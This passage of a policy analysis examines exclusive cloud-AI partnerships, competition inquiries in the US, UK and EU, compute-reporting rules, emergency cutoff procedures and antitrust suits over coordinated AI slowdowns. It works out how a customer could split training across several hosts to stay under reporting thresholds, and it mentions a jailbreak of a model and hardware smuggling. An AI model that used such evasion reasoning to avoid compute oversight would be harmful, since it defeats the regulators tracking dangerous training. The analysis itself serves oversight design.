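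One company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the spending commitment, but internal documents from several companies suggested that they saw the two as linked. A developer that needs both money and chips may accept a longer commitment than it would for chips alone.

Moving to another cloud also takes time. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its software to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

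The cloud providers' rights over their partners varied. According to press reports, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Executives at at least one provider could advise its partner, and at least one provider received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff thought such rights might give providers influence over their partners, but found that providers had used them to different degrees.

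At least one contract also barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers. This protected the cloud provider's sales, but it could also interfere with a cautious release. A developer that wanted to try a risky model on its own API first, where it could monitor the traffic itself, would have needed the provider's consent.

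### What the cloud providers learned about their partners

The FTC found that some cloud providers knew much more about their AI partners than an ordinary host, which knows how many chips a customer rents but not what the customer's code does. Several partnerships gave the cloud provider access to the developer's models, training methods or source code. At least one provider could see its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.

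Some of this knowledge came through engineers from one company, who could spend most of their time working with the other company's teams. One respondent called these exchanges "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In one document, a provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that would show what AI infrastructure would be needed.

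Staff treated this as a competition problem because all three cloud providers also develop models and could use what they learned against their partners. A safety regulator might value the same information, since few outsiders know a developer's methods so well. But the contracts gave cloud providers this access for business reasons rather than for oversight.

A provider that runs a model marketplace can see which models its customers use, including models from developers it has never invested in. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. A provider would still have this information if every exclusive contract ended, because it comes from running a marketplace that many developers use.

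### What the FTC did next

The FTC released the study on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman the following week. In August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

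The FTC also has a broader antitrust investigation into Microsoft that covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI. The press first reported it in November 2024, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency had sent formal demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. This investigation is a greater legal threat to Microsoft than the study was, because it could lead to a lawsuit.

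### Britain's reviews of the partnerships

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another, meaning enough to affect the other's commercial policy. The deal must also be large enough in the UK. The CMA decided that none of the three qualified.

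| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved up to control |

The CMA said its decision on Microsoft did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It took into account that OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for computing after the two companies amended their agreement in January 2025. Microsoft's loosening of the exclusivity therefore made the CMA less likely to find that the company controlled OpenAI.

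In June 2024, the European Commission similarly said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. It then asked Microsoft whether the exclusivity terms could harm competitors.

Merger law is poorly suited to exclusive compute deals because it applies to changes in who controls a company. A sole supplier can decide how fast a developer grows without owning any of it, because the supplier's power comes from the contract and the lack of alternative compute.

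### Britain's cloud decision

The CMA also spent almost two years investigating the whole cloud infrastructure market. On 31 July 2025, it concluded in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that competition was "not working well". Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK customers' spending, according to BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* (2025). City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* put their combined share at up to 70%. City AM valued the market at £10.5 billion, while BTW Media valued it at £15 billion.

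A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares. If Amazon and Microsoft had 35% each, they alone would contribute:

35² + 35² = 2,450

Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. But these market shares cover all cloud services, so they don't show who holds the specialised chips that frontier models need.

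The CMA was concerned about technical and commercial obstacles to switching cloud providers, and about Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft can make it more expensive to run its widely used business software on a competitor's cloud than on Azure. This can tie customers to Azure even if no contract requires them to stay. Microsoft and Amazon objected to the CMA's conclusions.

The CMA's inquiry group ended this investigation by recommending that the authority use its newer powers over digital markets to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", rather than by imposing remedies. If the CMA gave them that status, it could set rules for their conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says* (2025). Those rules could cover licensing, fees or how well different clouds work together.

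Computer Weekly reported that the CMA's board was expected to consider the recommendation in early 2026. On the case page for its *Cloud services market investigation*, the CMA lists the inquiry as closed and says it is reviewing options for further investigations of this kind. The recommendation does not oblige either company to change anything. The CMA would first have to investigate and designate a company, then consult on specific rules.

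### The EU's gatekeeper investigations

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. The Act imposes extra duties on large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper must let business users move their data and must not use those users' private data to compete with them.

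Neither cloud met the Act's usual numerical thresholds, which suit consumer services better than services sold to companies. The Commission therefore had to consider whether each was still an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In a third investigation, it examined whether the Act's duties suited cloud computing.

The Commission aimed to finish the first two investigations in about 12 months. A gatekeeper has six months to comply after its designation, so even decisions made on schedule would have taken full effect around May 2027, more than a year after OpenAI became free to sell its API on any cloud.

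Gatekeeper rules could still affect the remaining concentration. If Amazon and Microsoft had to make their services work better with competitors' services, their business customers could leave more easily. But the rules would not create new data centres or chips, so a developer that needed a very large cluster would probably still have to rent from one of the same few companies.

### The Data Act's switching rules

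Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to leave their provider. Its switching rules apply to providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

- A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch.
- It must normally complete the switch within 30 days after the notice period. If that is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months.
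- Since January 2024, it has been able to charge no more for switching than the switch costs it. From 12 January 2027 it can charge nothing, including for moving the data out.
- A customer that uses two clouds at the same time may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

These rules do much less for a frontier developer than for a smaller customer. The Act's ban on switching charges does not cover early termination penalties or cancel minimum payments. A developer that had promised to spend $10 billion could move its data for free and still owe much of the money.

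The Act also doesn't require a provider to rewrite a customer's software or develop new technology for it. OpenAI needed at least 17 months to move to Azure, more than twice the seven-month limit. A legal deadline for the old provider would not help much if the developer's code could not yet run on the new provider's chips.

### The ChatGPT users' case against Microsoft

On 13 October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. They wanted to represent all subscribers since November 2022. Their lawyers' argument, in Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), has four steps:

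1. OpenAI needs computing to answer each request, and its contract let it buy that computing only from Microsoft.
2. Microsoft also competes with ChatGPT through its own assistant, Copilot.
3. Microsoft restricted OpenAI's supply while it prepared Copilot, so OpenAI could serve fewer requests and released features later.
4. Subscribers consequently paid too much for a worse product, and Microsoft profited through its share of OpenAI's revenue.

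The subscribers argued that they got less for their money, not that their monthly bills had risen. Most had paid about $20 a month throughout. At that price, for example, a chip shortage that cut a subscriber's limit from 400 requests a month to 200 would double the price per request from 5 to 10 cents.

The subscribers were challenging an agreement, not a refusal to deal, so this was not an essential facilities claim. They called the agreement "horizontal", meaning one between competitors. Courts automatically condemn some horizontal agreements to limit output, without studying the market. They normally judge an exclusive contract between a supplier and a customer by weighing its harms against its benefits. Microsoft was both OpenAI's supplier and its competitor, so which approach applied depended heavily on the label. The subscribers argued that Microsoft should lose under either approach.

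Their main evidence was a price cut. They said that on 10 June 2025, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing from Google and the price of one of OpenAI's most advanced models fell by 80%. They called this a natural experiment that showed the effect of the exclusivity.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI is unlikely to have moved enough work to Google's machines in a day to lower its costs much, and it attributed the price cut to more efficient software. Microsoft had already begun to loosen the exclusivity in January. The cut also applied to the API, while several plaintiffs were still paying about $20 a month for ChatGPT in October.

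The subscribers also pointed out that OpenAI's prices were 136 to 200 times those of competitors after the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market in early 2025. Much of that gap could have other causes, such as DeepSeek's cheaper methods or differences between the models. Anthropic also charged several times DeepSeek's prices, although Microsoft did not control its computing.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have gained from limiting OpenAI's computing supply. Suppose each ChatGPT subscription brought Microsoft $4 in shared revenue and $2 in profit on computing, while each Copilot subscription brought it $12 in profit. Microsoft would lose $6 for each subscriber who left ChatGPT and gain $12 for each of those who moved to Copilot, so it would gain overall only if more than half of them moved to Copilot. The subscribers who sued acknowledged that Microsoft's share of revenue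 should have made it want OpenAI to sell more, but they argued that the exclusivity changed this incentive.

A simpler explanation is that Microsoft did not have enough chips. The FTC noted that Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". Even then, exclusivity could have harmed OpenAI by preventing it from looking for spare machines elsewhere. The subscribers' case would then be about a contract that made a shortage worse, rather than a plan to hold back a competitor.

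### What the judge decided

Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration, a private process outside court. The company relied on a clause in the terms that ChatGPT users accept from OpenAI, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative, according to Miller (2026) in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*.

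The judge then refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The subscribers had also sued under unfair competition law, which is probably the basis for the rest of the case.

The ruling makes the case much less dangerous for Microsoft. The subscribers had wanted triple damages, which depended on their antitrust claims, and possibly an order separating Microsoft's consumer AI business from the rest of the company. They had also asked the court to end the exclusivity, but the April 2026 amendment has since removed most of it.

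The dismissal does not establish that exclusive compute contracts are legal. ChatGPT users bought from OpenAI, not from Microsoft, so they had to show that restricting OpenAI's supply of computing power had harmed OpenAI's customers. OpenAI would have had a more direct claim but less reason to sue, since it needed Microsoft's machines and could renegotiate.

### Did law or business loosen the contracts?

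Commercial pressure was probably the main reason Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. Legal pressure may have strengthened OpenAI's position in the negotiations.

| Change | Legal pressure | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft leaves its observer seat on OpenAI's board, July 2024 | Inquiries in the US, UK and EU | Little that is public |
| A right of first refusal replaces exclusivity on new capacity, January 2025 | The FTC study, published four days earlier | OpenAI needed more machines and had new partners ready to build them |
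| The right of first refusal ends, October 2025 | The FTC's Microsoft investigation and the subscribers' new lawsuit | OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services |
| The exclusive licence and API hosting end, April 2026 | The lawsuit and the American and EU cloud investigations | OpenAI had made a large deal with Amazon that conflicted with Microsoft's rights |

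Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board is the clearest case of legal influence. Press reports at the time linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft lost little by leaving, and it kept receiving information from OpenAI afterwards.

The FTC study came out just before the January amendment but probably didn't cause it. Companies don't usually renegotiate a contract of that size in four days, and Microsoft and OpenAI had known about the inquiry for a year. The subscribers' lawsuit cannot have caused the October changes, because the two companies had already announced a preliminary agreement in September.

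*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking the federal government to review the two companies' contract. Such a threat is more credible when an authority is already investigating, so the FTC may have influenced the negotiations without bringing a case.

In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity with OpenAI and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). A competition authority that found the exclusivity illegal could have ended it without compensating Microsoft. But that would probably have taken years, and OpenAI needed to settle the conflict with its Amazon deal within months.

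A developer with less bargaining power might not get the same result. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and several cloud providers competing for its business. A small company tied to one cloud would have less to offer in exchange for release from the deal, and would depend more on the law.

### Where safety came into it

Safety oversight was a small part of these inquiries. In its orders, the FTC asked who influenced decisions to launch or discontinue products and to give others access to them. Those questions bear directly on who could stop a model, but the FTC's purpose was to understand competition. It did not ask for safety tests, incident reports or emergency shutdown plans. Safety came up in the study mainly in a remark by an OpenAI spokesperson, who said after Microsoft gave up its observer seat that regular stakeholder meetings would strengthen collaboration on "safety and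 security".

The British and European cloud investigations also concentrated on choice, prices and switching, because of the authorities' legal powers. The CMA can object to a fee that locks customers into one cloud, but it has no general duty to consider whether a second cloud can monitor a dangerous model as effectively as the first.

Competition law bears more directly on AI safety in disputes over slowing development. In 2026, users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" was an illegal restraint on competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their argument resembles the one against Microsoft, since both groups of users accuse competitors of holding back the supply of AI, but here the restraint may have a safety purpose.

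AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they can coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the idea. The phrase "moat-digging" suggests that companies already ahead would use a slowdown to keep newcomers out.

Cloud providers that jointly refused to run a dangerous model would face the same legal risk. An exclusive host could refuse without consulting competitors, but if one of four available hosts refuses, the developer may just use another.

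## Can the market be opened without losing oversight?

Authorities can probably oversee a model hosted on several clouds if every host has the same duties, or if the developer has to impose those duties on them by contract. American lawmakers have made the most progress on rules to keep foreign adversaries, especially China, from renting advanced chips, but regulators would learn very little about OpenAI or Anthropic from those rules.

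### The same duties for every large host

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made providers keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

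California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill from the same year, would have applied to American customers too. The operator of a very large computing cluster would have had to record the identity and purpose of any customer using enough computing to train a model the bill covered, and be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

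| Measure | Customers it covers | What it asks of hosts or their suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds | Verify identity, keep records, report some AI training | Not in force |
| SB 1047 cluster duties | Anyone using enough computing to train a covered model | Record identity and purpose, be able to shut down | Vetoed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Follow export controls on remote access | Passed the House; before the Senate in spring 2026 |
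| Cloud Security Act | Suspected foreign adversaries | Report misuse voluntarily | Introduced June 2026 |
| Commerce remote-access rule | Companies based in China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes | Get a licence for chips that serve them above a threshold | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The Commerce proposal lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training reports. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, and a 2026 Federal Register notice extended the national emergency that supports that order. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity-check part of the rule.

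*Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues, 2026), a commentary by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, describes a case in which such checks might have made a difference. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia chips through AWS that it could not have bought directly. Reuters found this in Chinese procurement documents. The 2024 proposal would have required AWS to identify the customer, but to report the university only if it was training a model the rule covered.

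The Cloud Security Act would let providers tell Commerce about suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary system may help providers that already want to report a customer, but it does little to get reports from those that would rather keep the customer's business.

### How large is a large customer?

The November rule applies to much smaller customers than a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, the calculation is:

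1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation and 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 760 H100s would take about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. American officials could therefore learn about a fairly small Chinese project but get no report of a far larger American one.

The rule adds up computing across an operator's linked data centres, so the operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. A customer who rents from two unconnected operators may still stay below the threshold at each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as data centres in third countries. Shenzhen University's rental would probably have fallen outside the rule if the machines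 were in the United States.

SB 1047 set a much higher threshold, covering only computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, would have qualified. SpaceX would have had to record what Anthropic was using the site for and maintain the ability to shut down Anthropic's work. But the bill gave little guidance on when a host should use that power, so it would not have helped settle whether Musk could "reclaim the compute" over harm to humanity.

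### Could the same rules favour the largest clouds?

Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. For the upper figure, it assumed that every American telecoms reseller also resells cloud computing, which is very unlikely. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the cloud providers had that information.

The Commerce Department expected a manager to spend about two weeks developing an identity-checking programme, plus time for checks, updates and annual certification. This cost would be negligible for a large cloud provider but might matter to a small one. The department also proposed exempting providers with good defences against abuse, which the largest companies could probably document most easily. Limiting the duties to hosts with very large clusters would avoid much of this problem.

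Commenters on an earlier version raised a stronger objection, that foreign customers would move to clouds based elsewhere. The United States would then lose the business and its view of what those customers did. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to Commerce, therefore opposes a blanket ban on Chinese customers. It favors checking the largest users, refusing those on government blacklists and persuading other countries to adopt similar rules. A government can tighten such controls later, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter cannot switch off a chip it has already sold.

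### Duties that follow the model

A law could instead make the developer responsible for every host it chooses. For example, the developer might have to tell the regulator which companies hold its weights, and share the weights only with hosts that agree to keep records, allow audits and stop the model within a set time. Anthropic already imposes some such conditions on the clouds that sell its strongest models, so the approach does not require a single host.

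Existing laws provide some of this oversight. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It leaves out the duties for cluster operators in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed a year before signing SB 53. The EU AI Act also puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the developer. Neither law requires a standard hosting contract with an emergency stop.

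Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India in 2022, reportedly without clearance from the companies' joint safety board, which learned of the test only later. If the law had required OpenAI to report every outside deployment to a regulator, OpenAI would have had to report the test once it learned of it. The regulator could then have questioned Microsoft before the wider release of Bing's chatbot.

OpenAI might still have struggled to impose strict terms on Microsoft, which was its only cloud provider and largest investor. A developer with several hosts can impose such terms more easily, because it can withdraw its model from a host that breaks them and keep serving customers elsewhere. Opening the market could therefore make developer-level duties easier to enforce.

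These duties are weakest when the developer is the problem. A company that hides a dangerous result from the public may also hide it from its hosts. Once a customer runs the model on a closed system, as the Pentagon does with Claude, the developer may be unable to check whether the customer is obeying the contract.

Export rules for model weights have also loosened. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed the export-control category created for AI model weights in January 2025. The government had already stopped enforcing the wider set of rules that included this category. Developers probably now have more say over which foreign hosts may hold their models, unless the government issues a specific order.

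### Who should hold the combined records?

Pooling cloud providers' records would let a regulator find customers who use a modest amount of computing at each provider but a very large amount in total. Heim and Egan suggested that American providers report to the Commerce Department every six months on how much AI computing they supply to each region. Under their proposal, providers would also share information about individual customers approaching a reporting threshold.

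The level at which reporting begins determines how easily a customer can avoid it. Suppose hosts must report anyone who uses a fraction *f* of the threshold. A customer who spreads a threshold-sized job equally among *n* hosts goes unreported only if:

*n* > 1 ÷ *f*

With reporting at 50% of the threshold, a customer could stay hidden by using three hosts. At 25% it would need five, and at 10%, eleven. Very few companies could find eleven suppliers with enough free chips, but a 10% level would also cover many customers who did not intend to train a frontier model.

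Pooling would have helped little with OpenAI before 2025, when Microsoft already had nearly the whole total. It would help more with Anthropic now, though the regulator would also need records from Anthropic's own data centres.

Someone would have to check the figures. Avellar and Grunewald say that Commerce's export office has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not be enough. They suggest that the office accredit private auditors to check how cloud providers screen their customers. No accreditation system exists yet, and auditors can be fooled. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to hide the smuggling of real servers to China.

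### Surveillance or a blind state?

A central register of computing use would itself concentrate power. An official who could see every large customer's usage might learn which company was preparing a new model, which was running short of chips and which depended on a single supplier. That information would be valuable to a thief or a competitor, and a hostile government could use it to work out where pressure would do the most harm.

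The danger is greater if the same government has already misused its power over AI companies, as a California court found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Officials who had a full list of Anthropic's suppliers and knew how much it used each one would have had more ways to misuse that power.

Supporters of customer checks answer that the government would see customers' identities but not their content. The *Issues* commentary compares the checks to banking rules, under which banks report suspicious activity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because banks also report many innocent customers. Still, officials would learn much less from a company's name and total chip-hours than from its prompts or code.

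Without such records, the government depends on what companies and journalists decide to tell it. That is how Shenzhen University's use of AWS became known, and in June 2026 officials acted against Fable 5 after calls from Amazon and other companies. Usage records would not have shown whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious, though. The government needed independent tests of the model to determine that.

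The case for collecting records is therefore strongest for the identities and total usage of very large users. These are few and mostly well-known companies, so the loss of privacy is small. The case is much weaker for pooling customers' conversations across clouds, which would expose millions of people in order to catch attackers who could switch to an open-weight model. A government could also keep the register in an agency that has no power to cut off anyone's access, and require a recorded reason each time another agency asks to see it.

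### Rules for cutting off access

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal contained a procedure for restricting foreign customers who used American clouds for cyberattacks. That procedure did not apply to Anthropic, but it offered much more process than the company and its customers received in June 2026.

| Question | 2024 proposal | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Did other departments have a say? | Commerce would consult State, Defense, Justice and others | No other department reviewed it |
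| Where would the reasons appear? | In the Federal Register | In a letter to Anthropic |
| How much notice? | 30 days after publication | None; it took effect at once |
| Would officials weigh harm to legitimate business? | Yes | They published no such assessment |

If Commerce had announced the June restrictions on 12 June with 30 days' notice, they would have begun on 12 July. Fable 5 had returned by 1 July, so customers would never have lost access to it. But a month's notice would be far too long if a model were helping someone attack a power grid.

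An emergency exception could allow an immediate order in such cases, expiring after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its evidence by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 came back. The official signing the order would also have to explain in writing why a narrower step, such as blocking one type of request, would not work. If several companies host the model, the order should go to each of them and to the developer, and each should confirm when it has stopped the model.

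Ordinary courts may be too slow for this. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling. A specialised panel could act faster, hear secret evidence and take technical advice from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The main objection is that judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so the panel might quickly approve nearly everything. Officials would still have to put their evidence in writing, which they had not done when Anthropic shut the models off.

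Private companies could follow a similar rule. Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf five days' notice before ending its access to some Claude models, while SpaceX and Anthropic must give each other 90 days' notice. A law could require long notice when a supplier ends service for commercial reasons, but allow immediate suspension for a suspected attack. An outside reviewer would then check the suspension, since a supplier might describe a commercial dispute as a safety problem.

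### Public and reserve computing

Public computing would give researchers and small developers an alternative if the large cloud providers refused them. SB 1047 included plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, and SB 53 revived them, though building it depends on state funding. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, partly with computing donated by technology companies, and researchers who use the donated computing still rely on those companies.

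A reserve large enough to protect a frontier developer would be extremely expensive. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in spring 2026, a year of computing on that scale costs $15 billion. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the national research resource over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is less than 3% of what Anthropic would pay this one supplier a year.

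A public cluster of that smaller size could not have replaced Colossus 1 if SpaceX had taken it back, but it could let government testers and university researchers run models without asking a cloud provider that has invested in the developer. A government might also pay private clouds to keep some chips available for hospitals and emergency services during an outage. Those chips would earn nothing most of the time, and they would be little use if a single fault or attack took down the cloud that held them.

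Public ownership also creates another powerful host. A government that licensed developers, held their usage records and rented them machines would have several ways to punish a critic. An independent board could reduce this risk by allocating computing under published criteria.

### When rivals coordinate on safety

If hosts or developers agree among themselves to limit AI, they could be making an illegal agreement between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four consumers alleged in *Buist v. Anthropic* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They want triple damages and an injunction.

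The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It cites no internal documents and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing the pace of frontier AI. Sam Altman responded for OpenAI two days later, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, described work already under way.

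| What the executives said | What the plaintiffs infer | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver | He was proposing an agreement and knew it was legally risky | That the essay was an offer to competitors and not a policy proposal |
| Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation | OpenAI accepted and went ahead despite the risk | That OpenAI agreed to slow its products |
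| Lehane said OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | The companies were carrying out the agreement | What they agreed to do, and whether SpaceX took part |

The plaintiffs would also have to show harm. They say the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, but a subscriber cannot easily prove how good a model would have been without the slowdown. Talking about safety tests is different from agreeing on when to release a product. The case is much weaker if Lehane was describing shared research on dangerous capabilities than if he meant a common limit on training.

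A good safety motive might not protect an actual agreement to slow down from antitrust liability, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978. The companies have more freedom to lobby for a law that would slow them all. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to such lobbying.

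### What would a waiver allow?

Amodei proposed a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, preferably with the government as mediator. It might let developers compare dangerous test results or warn each other about a new type of attack. AI companies have sought a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration has dismissed that exemption as a way to protect the leading companies from competition.

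The administration's objection is reasonable, because four leading developers that could jointly set the pace of progress could also agree on a pace that suited their finances, or set safety standards that a newcomer could not afford. A narrow waiver carries less risk if it excludes prices, customers and release dates, lets any developer join, and expires unless Congress renews it. A government official could attend the meetings and keep a record, although that would also give the government more influence over the companies.

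Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. A favourable answer would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress could give the companies reliable protection from such suits.

Cloud providers would need an antitrust waiver to exchange warnings about dangerous customers or agree to refuse them together. Sending records only to the government, as Heim and Egan recommend, reduces the antitrust risk because competitors do not see each other's data. If the law then requires each provider to stop serving a particular customer, the providers do not need to agree among themselves to refuse it.
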